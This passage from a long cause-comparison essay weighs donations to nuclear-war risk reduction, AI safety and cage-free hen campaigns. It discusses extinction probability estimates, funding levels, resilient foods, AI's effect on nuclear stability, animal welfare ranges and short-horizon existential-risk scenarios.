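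Besides the soot, the six billion figure assumes that international food trade stops completely, stored food runs out within months, and farmers do not switch to hardier crops. Robock and colleagues point out that they also left out things that would make matters worse, such as radioactive fallout and the loss of fertiliser and transport. Their result describes what could happen in a very bad case but does not give its probability. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

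### Why extinction is much less likely than mass death

Explosions alone could not kill everyone. An 800-kiloton warhead, a common size in Russia's arsenal, would kill nearly everyone within about 2.5 kilometres, an area of roughly 20 square kilometres. Cities and towns cover about 3.5 million square kilometres, so destroying them all would take around 175,000 such warheads. The world has about 12,000 warheads, and almost half of humanity lives outside urban areas.

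Nuclear winter is the more plausible route to extinction, but even scientists who expect severe cooling think extinction is unlikely. Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on a 2007 study, estimated that if a war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, the chance that nobody would survive would be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Even if 99.9% of humanity died, about eight million people would remain. Parts of the southern hemisphere would cool less, and one study found that New Zealand could still grow enough food for its people.

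Published estimates of the overall risk vary widely. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 0.07% for nuclear war leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, and its nuclear specialists gave 0.55%. 80,000 Hours gives a lower estimate because it thinks most of these figures overstate the danger from nuclear winter.

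### Grilo's estimate of six in a trillion

The lowest estimate in 80,000 Hours' table comes from Vasco Grilo, a researcher who writes about comparing charitable causes. In 2024 Grilo put the chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction at 5.93 in a trillion a year. That is about 170,000 times lower than the annual equivalent of 80,000 Hours' figure, although 80,000 Hours also counts existential catastrophes that leave survivors.

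Grilo combined two estimates. One came from past wars: after fitting 111 statistical models to their death tolls, he put the annual chance of a war large enough to kill everyone at 6.36 in 100 trillion. The other came from multiplying three steps:

| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war in a given year | 1.31% | A Metaculus forecast of 29% by 2050 |
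| The world then produces too little food | 4.22% | A simulation of warheads, targets, soot and harvests |
| The food shortage leads to extinction | 0.0001% | The typical lifespan of a mammal species |

The product is about 5.53 in 10 billion. The dispute over nuclear winter affects the second step, where Grilo used two estimates of how much soot an explosion sends into the stratosphere, one nearly 70 times the other. "Too little food" meant less than 1,910 calories per person a day, even if countries shared all food equally and fed people the crops they now give to livestock.

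He then took the geometric mean of the two results, which is the square root of their product:

√(6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 5.93 × 10⁻¹²

This method gives the very low estimate a lot of weight. An ordinary average of the same two numbers is about 47 times higher.

Critics object that a donor needs a probability that allows for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk is practically zero, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is one in a million a year. The right figure for that person's decisions is at least one in 100 million a year, about 1,700 times Grilo's estimate, even though the risk is much more likely to be practically zero.

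Grilo accepts that estimates should average over uncertainty but expects his own to stay extremely low. He points out that for the superforecasters to be right, his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk. One critic did not find that surprising, because when a model gives a minute probability, nearly all of the real risk may come from things the model left out. For example, a program that prints random digits has a one in 10²⁰⁰ chance of starting with 200 zeros, so if its output does start that way, the program almost certainly has a bug.

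Another objection concerns the third step. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so Grilo gave humanity a one-in-a-million chance of dying out after a collapse in food production. But a species' lifespan averages over all kinds of conditions, most of them much better than a famine. Someone could use the same figure for humanity's risk in an ordinary year, and a global famine would then appear to add no danger. Grilo answers that people are normally much safer than other mammals, and that a severe food shortage would raise their risk to the usual mammalian level. That is possible, but nothing in the fossil record shows that the risk would rise to that particular level.

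Correcting this step still leaves the risk far below the high estimates. Oman's range is 10 to 100 times Grilo's figure, even though it applies to a more severe nuclear winter. Using it in the three-step calculation gives at most about 5.5 in 100 million a year, about one sixty-fifth of the superforecasters' estimate. Grilo's exact number deserves little trust, but he has a good case that today's arsenals are very unlikely to kill everyone directly.

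### Shulman's reply: the indirect danger

Carl Shulman, who has long researched catastrophic risks, agrees, and thinks Ord's estimate is too high if it refers to direct extinction. But he argues that Grilo's calculation leaves out most of the existential risk from nuclear war, which comes from how a war would change the world for its survivors.

Even without a severe nuclear winter, a war that destroyed the nuclear powers could wreck the international cooperation that helps to control other dangers. It could also lead a government to release biological weapons from a secret programme while the war was disrupting other countries' defences against them. Such a war might also change who controls advanced AI. Shulman imagines a war between Russia and NATO that ruins the Western economies and their supply of computer chips, leaving China to dominate the world as powerful AI arrives. He thinks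 this would make a permanent dictatorship much more likely.

Shulman also warns against assuming that arsenals will stay at their present size. The world once had more than 70,000 warheads and is now far richer. If the United States and China spent as large a share of their economies on defence as America did in the 1950s, and half of that money went on nuclear weapons, he calculates that each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles. Over a decade or so they could add millions of warheads. An estimate based on today's stockpiles is therefore a poor guide to the risk later in the century, especially with no treaty in force.

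Grilo asked for evidence that nuclear war would make the release of biological weapons so much more likely. He also said he would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to a permanent AI dictatorship this century was below one in 100 million. 80,000 Hours is less dismissive but thinks the indirect effects could raise or lower the risk of existential catastrophe. Survivors might be more careful with dangerous technology or develop it more slowly. It guesses that the indirect effects are no more likely to cause such a catastrophe than the direct ones.

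This part of the disagreement rests on much weaker evidence than the dispute over soot, because no one can test how a world devastated by nuclear war would govern AI. Shulman's scenarios are specific enough to show that the risk of direct extinction is a poor measure of the whole danger, but he gives no probability for them, so they provide no estimate of how much to add to that risk.

Even so, Shulman would put most additional money into AI. He thinks an AI catastrophe would be larger and is more likely in the near term, and that an extra dollar spent on preventing one achieves more because the problem is more neglected and easier to make progress on. He has favoured giving nuclear projects less than 1% of what he would give AI. An exceptional project that sharply lowered the chance of war could save many lives now and improve the long-run future, but he says such projects are extremely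 scarce.

Grilo reaches the same ranking with a much more extreme ratio. He guesses that AI has a 0.001% chance of causing extinction each year, which is 1.7 million times his figure for nuclear war. He estimates that the world spends about 35 times as much on reducing nuclear risk as on reducing AI risk. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that AI poses about 60 million times as much extinction risk as nuclear war per dollar already spent on reducing each risk. Grilo does not believe that actual AI grants are that much better than nuclear ones, partly because of the indirect effects of nuclear war.

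That ratio is so large mainly because of the disputed nuclear estimate. Replacing that estimate alone with 80,000 Hours' 0.01% a century cuts the ratio from 60 million to about 350. Using the AI specialists' median from the 2022 tournament, 3% by 2100, would then raise it by a factor of nearly 40. The ratio favours AI in every case, but it leaves out how much a particular grant would achieve.

### What an extra dollar can change

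80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend around $30 million a year on nuclear security. Governments spend far more, but much of it has little to do with preventing a large war. The American agency responsible for nuclear weapons had a budget of about $25 billion. It spent $19.8 billion of this on modernising the weapons and about $2.5 billion on preventing proliferation, countering terrorism and preparing for emergencies. 80,000 Hours guesses that governments together spend about $10 billion on reducing nuclear risk, which it discounts to perhaps $1 billion because so little of that addresses war between major powers. It describes these figures as extremely uncertain.

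Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to figures in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. The MacArthur Foundation, then the field's largest philanthropic funder, made its final nuclear grants in 2023. It treated its large programmes as temporary and decided to end the nuclear one after a review midway through, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a shortfall of about $5 million a year after counting new donors, and thought the field needed much more than a replacement for that money.

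A new group of funders made its first open call for proposals in 2025 and announced the results in January 2026. It received nearly 500 applications and chose 12, which will share $5.44 million, according to the Carnegie Corporation's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026). Some of the rejected projects were probably weak, but there are plenty of applicants for funding.

Whether nuclear work is neglected depends on whether government spending is counted. Grilo counts it, on the assumption that governments have already taken the best opportunities. His critics reply that governments will not pay outsiders to challenge their own weapons policies, so that work can go undone despite a large public budget. A large budget can even make the work more valuable, because a small grant that improves how officials spend billions may achieve more than the same grant in a field with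 no public money. Ruhl cites Cooperative Threat Reduction, an American programme that helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the cold war, as a case where donors drew early attention to a problem and governments then paid for most of the solution.

If only philanthropic money counts, Grilo's factor of 35 no longer applies, because donors spend more on AI safety than on nuclear security. This reduces the gap between the causes but doesn't eliminate it.

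Even if a field is short of money, donors still have to decide what to fund within it, and the best choice is not always clear. For example, experts disagree about whether a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would make the world safer. Such a promise could reduce the chance of a mistaken launch, but it could also encourage conventional wars that later turn nuclear. Ruhl suggests paying more attention to what happens after the first explosion, because most donors concentrate on preventing it and the largest wars would do far more damage than small ones. Such projects include ways to stop a limited war from escalating and plans for feeding survivors.

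Nuclear work can also look worthwhile even without considering extinction. One research group estimated that lobbying for smaller arsenals prevents 5,250 times as much ill health and early death per dollar as the best charities for the global poor. Grilo expects closer study to cut that figure by 99%, which would still leave lobbying about 50 times as cost-effective.

### Resilient foods against AI safety

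Only a few studies have compared a nuclear project directly with work on AI. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) did so for resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from microbes grown in tanks, which people could produce with little or no sunlight. The idea is that research and planning now would help countries feed people after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, making it less likely that civilisation would collapse and never recover.

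Their paper, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compares resilient foods with work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The team entered a range of values for each uncertain number and ran the model many times. The version that used a survey of risk researchers gave about 84% confidence that the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would be more cost-effective than spending on AGI safety. The confidence was about 98% for earlier dollars, which would go to the best opportunities.

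Those percentages show how often one option beat the other in the model, so they depend heavily on its assumptions. The paper's two versions assume that a full-scale nuclear war would reduce the value of the long-term future by 24% and 7%. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, which describes an earlier version of the comparison, lists several ways this could happen: a weakened humanity might later die in a natural disaster, the trauma might lead to global totalitarianism, or AGI might lock in worse values. These resemble Shulman's indirect dangers, and the evidence for their size is just as weak. If the assumed reduction were only 0.1%, most of the advantage would disappear.

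The people who built the model also gave unusually high estimates of nuclear risk. In 2018 David Denkenberger put the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.3%, which implies about 20% by 2100. Anders Sandberg's figure was 0.1% a year. These are the two highest annual estimates in 80,000 Hours' table, and both are well above the range of 0.005% to 1% a century in its summary.

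Denkenberger also has a direct interest in the answer. He co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches resilient foods and relies on donations. ALLFED's website promotes the paper as evidence that these foods should be a top priority. That does not make the result wrong, and experts often work for organisations devoted to their subject. The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, commissioned outside evaluations, and Denkenberger and colleagues replied to them in 2023. But a donor should want someone without a stake in either cause to repeat the comparison with newer estimates for AI.

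Producing food may also be easier than getting it to people. In some models, the world could prevent most or even all famine deaths after a nuclear war if trade continued and farmers adapted quickly. But in the 2007–2008 rice crisis, exporting countries restricted sales abroad to protect their own people. The pressure to do so would be far greater after a nuclear war, and seaweed farms would not help countries that could no longer buy the harvest. Shulman would judge food projects mainly by the lives they could save in poor countries outside the war, and would look to work on AI for effects on future generations.

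### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

Nuclear deterrence works only if each country believes that enough of its rival's weapons would survive an attack to strike back. AI could weaken that belief by helping militaries search satellite images and other data for hidden missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its arsenal in a surprise attack would have a reason to fire early in a crisis. Better missile defences could have a similar effect if they made an attacker think it could stop the missiles that survived its first strike.

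AI could also cause mistakes. If a country used it to interpret warnings or recommend a response, leaders might have less time to question a false alarm, and the AI might report as real an attack that someone like Petrov would doubt. Hackers using AI could attack the satellites and communications systems used to warn of missiles. Since many of these systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, even an attack meant for a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear one.

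AI could make an accidental nuclear war less likely by making warning systems more accurate, which would give leaders better information and more time. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether AI in nuclear command systems would help or harm overall, but suggests identifying and prohibiting the most dangerous uses before any country adopts them.

Because of these links, the donor's first two options overlap. Forecasters might count a nuclear war that began with an AI error as an AI catastrophe, a nuclear one, or both, so adding the two risks could count the same deaths twice. A project to keep humans in control of launch decisions could be funded from either budget.

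## Putting animal suffering on the same scale as human lives

Cage-free campaigns, the donor's third option, require no forecast of a catastrophe. They do require a way to turn a hen's better life into human units. The usual method multiplies five inputs:

- the number of hens helped per dollar
- the years each hen spends in better conditions
- how much better those years are for her
- the probability that hens are sentient, meaning that they can feel pleasure and pain at all
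- a hen's welfare range, if she is sentient

The product is the number of DALYs averted per dollar. Strictly it is a number of DALY-equivalents, since the years belong to hens.

### Hens per dollar

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends animal charities to donors, estimated in its 2025 review of The Humane League that pressing companies to keep their cage-free promises helps about 11 hens per dollar, with a range of 2 to 44. The Humane League's own figure is about 2.

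Much of the gap comes from how the two groups treat time. ACE assumes that campaigns speed up changes companies would otherwise have made later, so it estimates how many years of caging each campaign prevents. The Humane League argues in *Cost-effectiveness of THL’s corporate cage-free campaigns* that hens would have almost no chance of leaving cages without campaigners, so it doesn't estimate a number of years and counts only the immediate move out of cages. Its estimate is lower than ACE's, even though it has more faith in the campaigns.

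Rethink Priorities needed a figure for its Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations between global health, animals and catastrophic risks. It multiplied the charity's figure of two hens per dollar by 6 to 15 to allow for the years gained. It then cut the result by 70%, to between 3.6 and 9 hens, because the next dollar probably achieves less than past dollars did. Giving this range and ACE's equal weight produced an estimate of 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

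The 70% is a rough guess, and Rethink Priorities did not apply it to ACE's half of the blend. Vasco Grilo, whose nuclear estimate appeared in the previous section, pointed out that ACE's figure is also an average over $7.65 million of spending. The next dollar will probably do less, because the most willing companies changed first and ACE found that most companies with 2025 deadlines were not reporting progress.

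An older study, Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, also warned that it did not estimate the effect of an additional dollar. *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare* took 54 hen-years per dollar as the past average for cage-free work and divided it by five to get 10.8. These methods all give about ten, but they share some data and guesses, so their agreement is weak support for that figure.

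### How much better a cage-free year is

Rethink Priorities illustrates the conversion with hypothetical percentages. It supposes that caged hens are 50% as badly off as a hen can be, and cage-free hens 25%. Moving a hen out of a cage then improves her welfare by 25% of the distance between a neutral life and the worst possible one.

The research organisation Welfare Footprint has tried to measure animal suffering in hours of pain. Its researchers take the injuries, diseases and frustrations that studies report on commercial farms, estimate how long each one hurts, and grade the pain as annoying, hurtful, disabling or excruciating. According to *Welfare Footprint Project*, a hen raised in an indoor cage-free aviary instead of a conventional cage is spared, on average, about 4,645 hours of annoying pain, 2,313 of hurtful pain and 275 of disabling pain.

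Adding these hours together requires weighting each kind of pain by its intensity. Grilo treats disabling pain as ten times as intense as hurtful pain, and annoying pain as a tenth as intense. He also assumes that a day of hurtful pain cancels out a day of full health. With those weights, the hen gains the equivalent of about 230 days of full health, or 0.63 of a year. Nobody knows the right weight for disabling pain in a hen, and if it were 100 times as intense as hurtful pain, she would gain the equivalent of about three and a half years of full health.

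A hen's gain also depends on the type of cage she leaves. Furnished cages give hens a little more space, a nest and a perch. Moving her from a furnished cage to an aviary avoids 1,410 hours of hurtful pain and 4,065 hours of annoying pain, or about 0.21 of a year using Grilo's weights.

ACE reports its results in Suffering-Adjusted Days, a unit developed by AIM (2024), an organisation that helps people start charities. One such day is as bad as a day of disabling pain for one human, after adjusting for sentience and welfare range. Using its own version of the unit, ACE estimates 88 Suffering-Adjusted Days per dollar, with a range of 17 to 351, and it gave the figure only moderate weight in its review. In April 2026 AIM began to prioritise separate totals for each grade of pain because it was so unsure how to add them up.

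### Where welfare ranges come from

No instrument can measure how intense an animal's pain is, so from 2021 to 2023 Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project looked for indirect evidence. Oxford University Press later published the work as *Weighing Animal Welfare*, edited by the philosopher Bob Fischer. Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the main result is that many farmed animals can probably feel pains fairly close in intensity to human pains.

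The project began with what pleasure and pain might be for. They may push an animal towards what is good for it, help it choose between options, or help it learn. If so, animals that form richer concepts, make more complex decisions or have a wider range of emotions may also have more intense experiences. The researchers searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits that might indicate these abilities. These traits included parental care and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop doing something that used to earn a reward and switch to something else.

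The researchers scored each trait as probably present, probably absent or unknown, and built several models to turn the scores into welfare ranges. One model adds up the traits, another relies on features of the nervous system, and a third gives every species the same range as humans. In the book, they give these models weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and acknowledge that reasonable people could choose other weights.

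The original estimates include two more adjustments. An animal that perceives more moments per second might fit more suffering into an hour, so the researchers made a partial allowance for how fast a light must flicker before each species sees it as steady. They then multiplied by the probability that the species is sentient. The results for hens and shrimps, as fractions of the human range, were:

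| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Shrimps | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The top figure for shrimps is above 1 because of the adjustment for speed. Expected value calculations should use the mean instead of the median. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical document from the project, gives shrimps a mean of 0.19, more than six times the median in the same table. For hens, the mean and median are almost equal.

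A hen's range of 0.332 compares the intensity of its experiences with a person's at a given moment. People live much longer than hens, so the range does not mean that three hens are worth one person. The range also assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare. Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting hedonism might cut its estimates by about two thirds, but not by much more.

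The figures already include the chance that the animal feels nothing, so multiplying by that chance again would count it twice. Some donors may still want to see that chance separately from how much the animal feels if it feels anything. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that helping a chicken that has a 50% chance of feeling pain is a gamble, unlike helping one that certainly feels half as much as a person. A donor who dislikes risk may prefer to help the second chicken.

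### The sum from end to end

The table uses ACE's central estimate for hens and the illustrative 25% gain. Commercial hens usually lay for a little over a year, so the table counts one year per hen. The last column shows the result if only that row's input changes.

| Input | Central value | Low and high values | DALYs per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens helped per dollar | 11 | 2 to 44 | 0.17 to 3.7 |
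| Years per hen | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.91 to 1.4 |
| Gain per year, as a share of a year at her best | 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.63 | 0.77 to 2.3 |
| Welfare range, including sentience | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.006 to 2.4 |

The central values give 11 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.332, or about 0.91 DALYs per dollar, so the donor's $10,000 would avert about 9,100 DALYs. Using Rethink Priorities' blended range of 3.6 to 29 hens instead of ACE's gives 0.3 to 2.4 DALYs per dollar.

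The welfare range affects the answer far more than any other input. Its high value is more than 400 times its low value, compared with a factor of 22 for the number of hens.

The calculation also assumes that a hen's worst experience is as far from neutral as her best. If hens can instead suffer nine times as intensely as they can enjoy themselves, and people's lives are never worse than neutral, Rethink Priorities' method implies that the same campaign does nine times as much good.

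At the $3,000 per life mentioned earlier, and with 60 healthy years gained for each life saved, the cheapest life-saving programmes cost $50 per DALY, which is 0.02 DALYs per dollar. On these figures, the cage-free campaign does about 45 times as much good per dollar. It does more good than saving human lives as long as a hen's welfare range is above roughly 0.7% of a person's. At the 5th percentile estimate of 0.2%, it does only about a quarter as much.

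Published ratios vary just as widely. *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings* cites estimates that cage-free campaigns were 1,500, 60 and 35 times as cost-effective as leading global health work. The first came from Grilo and the other two from Rethink Priorities, so even one organisation's methods produced different estimates.

### Did the method favour animals?

*Is RP’s Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* identifies four choices that raised the animals' scores, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. One was the choice of researchers, many of whom were animal specialists. The paper does not claim that any of the four choices was wrong. *Reasons to be skeptical of Rethink Priorities’ moral weights* adds that the team relied on its own judgement to choose the models and traits and to weight them.

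Some of its own results look odd to Rethink Priorities. It finds it implausible that bees score higher than salmon, for example, but left the scores alone because it had no principled way to correct them. It also accepts that its estimates are probably too high in one respect, because studies rarely show that an animal lacks a trait, although many species must lack some of the traits studied. It suggests discounting the estimates by perhaps 25% to 50% for this, and says 90% would be unreasonable. However, it also counted missing evidence against the animals, which lowered the estimates.

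A 50% discount would reduce the donor's result from 0.91 to about 0.46 DALYs per dollar, still well above the figure for saving human lives. A more damaging doubt is that traits like reversal learning may be unrelated to how much an animal suffers, in which case better scoring would not help.

### Counting neurons instead

The main alternative starts from the number of neurons in an animal's brain and nervous system. Grilo uses the formula:

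welfare range = (animal's neurons ÷ human's neurons)^*k*

The exponent *k* sets how quickly an animal's welfare range falls as its number of neurons falls. If *k* is 0, every animal has the same range as a person. If it is 1, an animal with half as many neurons as a person has half the range, and if it is 2, a quarter. Grilo regards anything from 0 to 2 as reasonable but prefers 0.5.

A hen has roughly one four-hundredth as many neurons as a person. Keeping the other inputs from the worked example gives:

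| Exponent | Hen's welfare range | DALYs per dollar | Compared with saving lives at $50 per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.75 | About 140 times as good |
| 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.88 | About 44 times as good |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | About 7 times as good |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.007 | About a third as good |
| 2 | 0.000006 | 0.00002 | Less than a thousandth as good |

An exponent of about 0.19 nearly reproduces the ranges in Fischer's book, so the dispute can be described as a disagreement about what the exponent should be. At an exponent of 2, Grilo calculates that the top charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates programmes for the global poor, are 135 times as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns. The table's last row is even less favourable to hens because it assumes a smaller gain for each hen and a lower cost per human life saved than Grilo does.

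Shrimps have about a millionth as many neurons as people, so the choice of exponent matters even more for them. At an exponent of 1, their welfare range is about 31,000 times smaller than Rethink Priorities' median. In the simple version of Rethink Priorities' online tool for donors, the lowest nonzero weight for shrimps is 0.1% of a human's range. Grilo objected that he and several others, including the philosopher William MacAskill, would choose a far lower weight, though not zero. The organisation replied that donors with such detailed views could set their own weights in the tool's advanced mode.

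Rethink Priorities argues that neuron counts should be one measure among several. Nobody has shown that having more neurons makes pain more intense, and many neurons have other functions, such as controlling movement. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a person, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which is closely involved in coordinating movement. A strictly proportional rule would still imply that elephants can suffer three times as intensely as people. Neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections, so two animals with equal counts could have very different experiences.

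These are good objections to treating any exponent as established, but they do not show that a hen's range is near a third. Grilo says he doesn't know how to rule out high exponents, and he worries that researchers weight rival models on almost no evidence. He compares this to asking seven-year-olds how gravity weakens with distance. If most chose the right formula and some chose wildly wrong ones, averaging their answers would produce nonsense.

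Defenders of animal work reply that an unsure donor should average over the possibilities, and that the average favours hens. If the exponents 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 are equally likely, the hen's average range is about 0.26, almost all of it from the exponent of 0. The campaign is then still about 36 times as good as saving lives.

But a donor who relies on the average is relying heavily on the choice of unit. If a hen's range is the unit, a person's range is 1, 20, 400 or 160,000 times as large, and the average is about 40,000. The same probabilities therefore make a hen worth about a quarter of a person when the unit is human, but about one forty-thousandth when the unit is a hen. Philosophers call this the two envelopes problem. Some argue for using human welfare as the fixed unit, since people know their own experiences directly, and this gives hens the higher value.

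In *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, an online exchange from April 2026, one side argued that even a convincing case that a small animal is sentient leaves open whether its welfare is large enough to affect a decision. The other replied that, without a theory linking neurons to welfare, nobody should be confident that animals with simple brains have tiny welfare ranges. Both points seem right, so a donor faces a very wide range of possible weights for small animals' welfare.

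### Objections that no conversion settles

Some people accept that a hen may suffer intensely but think her suffering matters less than a person's. On this view, people have a higher moral status, perhaps because they can plan a life, form deep relationships and take responsibility for what they do. Rethink Priorities considers the view very hard to defend. One difficulty is that newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities lack these abilities, yet few people would discount their pain. Someone could answer that being human is enough, but would then have to explain why species matters.

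Higher moral status for humans can at least be included in the calculation as another multiplier. In the worked example, saving human lives does more good only if a person's welfare counts more than about 45 times as much as the same amount of a hen's. Many people probably do hold a view that strong. The calculation doesn't prove them wrong, but it makes clear how much more weight they must give to human welfare.

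Rights views fit the calculation much less well. Someone who believes animals have rights may hold that caging a hen wrongs her however much pain she feels, just as imprisoning an innocent person is wrong even in a comfortable prison. Halving her suffering does not halve that wrong, and a cage-free farm still confines and kills her. Some who hold this view would support the campaign as a step towards ending animal farming, while others would refuse to ask for better farms because they think animal farming should not exist.

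A donor who believes animals have a right not to be caged cannot work out from that right alone how much to spend on stopping other people from violating it, or how to weigh those violations against human deaths. Rethink Priorities includes simplified versions of duty-based theories in its fund, but acknowledges that they only approximate the theories' recommendations and do not follow their reasoning.

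A third group doubts that anyone can compare welfare across species at all. Fischer, in *Weighing Animal Welfare*, agrees that there is no accepted method. Comparison is difficult even within a species. If one pig squeals and another stays quiet, the first may be in more pain or may just be noisier. Faunalytics' *The Challenges Of Making Animal Welfare Comparisons* explains that researchers handle this by assuming either that the animals can feel equally strongly or that they express the same feeling in similar ways. Both assumptions are much harder to justify when comparing a hen with a person.

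It may be impossible to compare animal suffering with human lives, but that would not be a reason to ignore animals. If no comparison is possible, the claim that a hen counts for nothing is as baseless as the claim that it counts for a third as much as a human. A donor who thinks the comparison is impossible needs some other way to divide the money.

### The animals in the soil

Farmed animals eat crops, so changing how many animals people farm, or how the animals are fed, also changes how much land people cultivate. This changes the number of ants, termites, mites, springtails and nematodes in the soil. Grilo (2025) added these soil animals to his calculations in *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way*. Each one has a tiny welfare range on most of his assumptions, but there are so many that their combined welfare can exceed that of the hens.

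At his preferred exponent of 0.5, Grilo found that buying beef did more than three times as much good per dollar as cage-free campaigns, and GiveWell's top charities did about nine times as much. Most of the benefit came from extra farmland, which does good if it has fewer soil animals than the land it replaces and if those animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness. If their lives are good on balance, having fewer of them does harm.

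Grilo used an exponent of about 0.19, counted only ants and termites among the soil animals, and estimated that cage-free campaigns cause a net loss of 86 years of healthy life per dollar. That loss is nearly 100 times the benefit to hens in the worked example. He has since said that he has very little idea whether the campaigns increase or decrease welfare overall.

He finds that for exponents from 0 to 1, effects on soil animals are much larger than effects on the animals a campaign is meant to help, such as hens. At an exponent of 2, soil animals and hens both matter far less, and saving human lives does much more good than helping either.

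Anyone who multiplies small welfare ranges by large numbers will find the argument for buying beef to benefit termites hard to dismiss, though few donors will act on it. The same uncertainty about soil animals applies to health charities, because the people they save eat food that takes up land. A donor could reasonably exclude soil animals because nobody knows whether their lives are good or bad, but how to handle that ignorance is the donor's decision and can't be derived from the calculation.

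### What is known about the hens

The evidence on caged hens is much firmer, though it has gaps. Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* notes that a hen in a battery cage has less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper. ACE thinks there is strong evidence that cage-free hens suffer significantly less.

Some of the evidence on animal welfare is weak or incomplete. *The welfare of laying hens in conventional cages and alternative systems* collected studies published between 1974 and 2011, but compared simple averages because the data did not allow the intended meta-analysis. In *animal welfare has an evidence problem*, matthes (2026) argued that even some of the most prominent ways of helping animals have surprisingly weak evidence behind them. matthes has stopped donating to animal charities but wants more money and talent to go into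 the cause. Welfare Footprint's work also leaves a gap, since it found no clear difference between housing systems in the rarest and worst grade of pain.

These doubts are mainly about how much a change of housing helps. Researchers can examine hens now by counting broken bones and watching how the birds behave. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the probability that chickens are sentient below 30%, and most of its uncertainty is about other questions. The donor can be far more confident that hens are suffering in cages today than that any given AI or nuclear catastrophe will happen, but examining hens has not shown how much their pain should count compared with a person's.

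## The comparison when only the next few generations count

Some people who want more work on preventing extinction think it can be justified without appealing to the distant future. They argue that an AI catastrophe could kill people alive now and their children, and that this is reason enough for a large effort. If they are right, a donor could compare AI safety with bednets and cage-free campaigns in DALYs without deciding what millions of years of civilisation would be worth.

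### Why leave out the far future

Many people do not accept that it would be an enormous loss if future generations never existed. They think morality requires helping people, not creating more of them. Philosophers call such views person-affecting.

Even people who value future generations may not want to base public policy on their interests. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the appeal to future generations would demand too much. A government that fully accepted it would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters would remove it from office. The value of the far future also depends on how dangerous later centuries will be, which is very hard to predict.

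In 2023 Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, tested what she called the common-sense case for reducing existential risk. She gave equal weight to everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years and no weight to anyone later. The shorter period ends roughly when her grandchildren would die, and the longer one when her great-great-grandchildren would. She assumed that the population and quality of life would stay close to present levels or rise slightly, and she left animals out when valuing the prevention of extinction.

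### Duffy's twelve scenarios

Duffy made up twelve existential risk projects, each costing $100 million. Four numbers define each one: the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the harm if it backfires, and the basis points of risk it removes per $1 billion if it succeeds. They combine like this:

expected cut = chance of any effect × (chance of good × cut − chance of harm × relative size of backfire × cut)

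Scenario 1 has a 20% chance of any effect and, if there is one, a 55% chance that it is good. Suppose success cuts the risk by two basis points per $1 billion and a backfire is 40% as large, both within Duffy's ranges. The expected cut is then 0.2 × (0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 0.4 × 2), or about 0.15 basis points per $1 billion.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 7 | Scenario 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
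| Chance of any effect | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that an effect is good | 55% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Size of a backfire, as a share of the intended cut | 10–100% | 10–60% | 10–60% | 10–60% |
| Basis points cut per $1 billion if it succeeds | 0.5–5 | 0.5–5 | 5–15 | 50–150 |
| Expected basis points cut per $1 billion | 0.15 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 72 |
| DALYs averted per $1,000 | 13 | 188 | 844 | 8,525 |
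| Duffy's judgement | Extremely plausible | Plausible | Possible | Implausible |

Scenarios 1 and 4 remove the same amount of risk when they succeed. But scenario 4 does about 14 times as much good, mainly because its overall chance of success is 81%, compared with 11% for scenario 1. Each has a 9% chance of backfiring, so the possible harm also cancels a much larger share of scenario 1's expected benefit.

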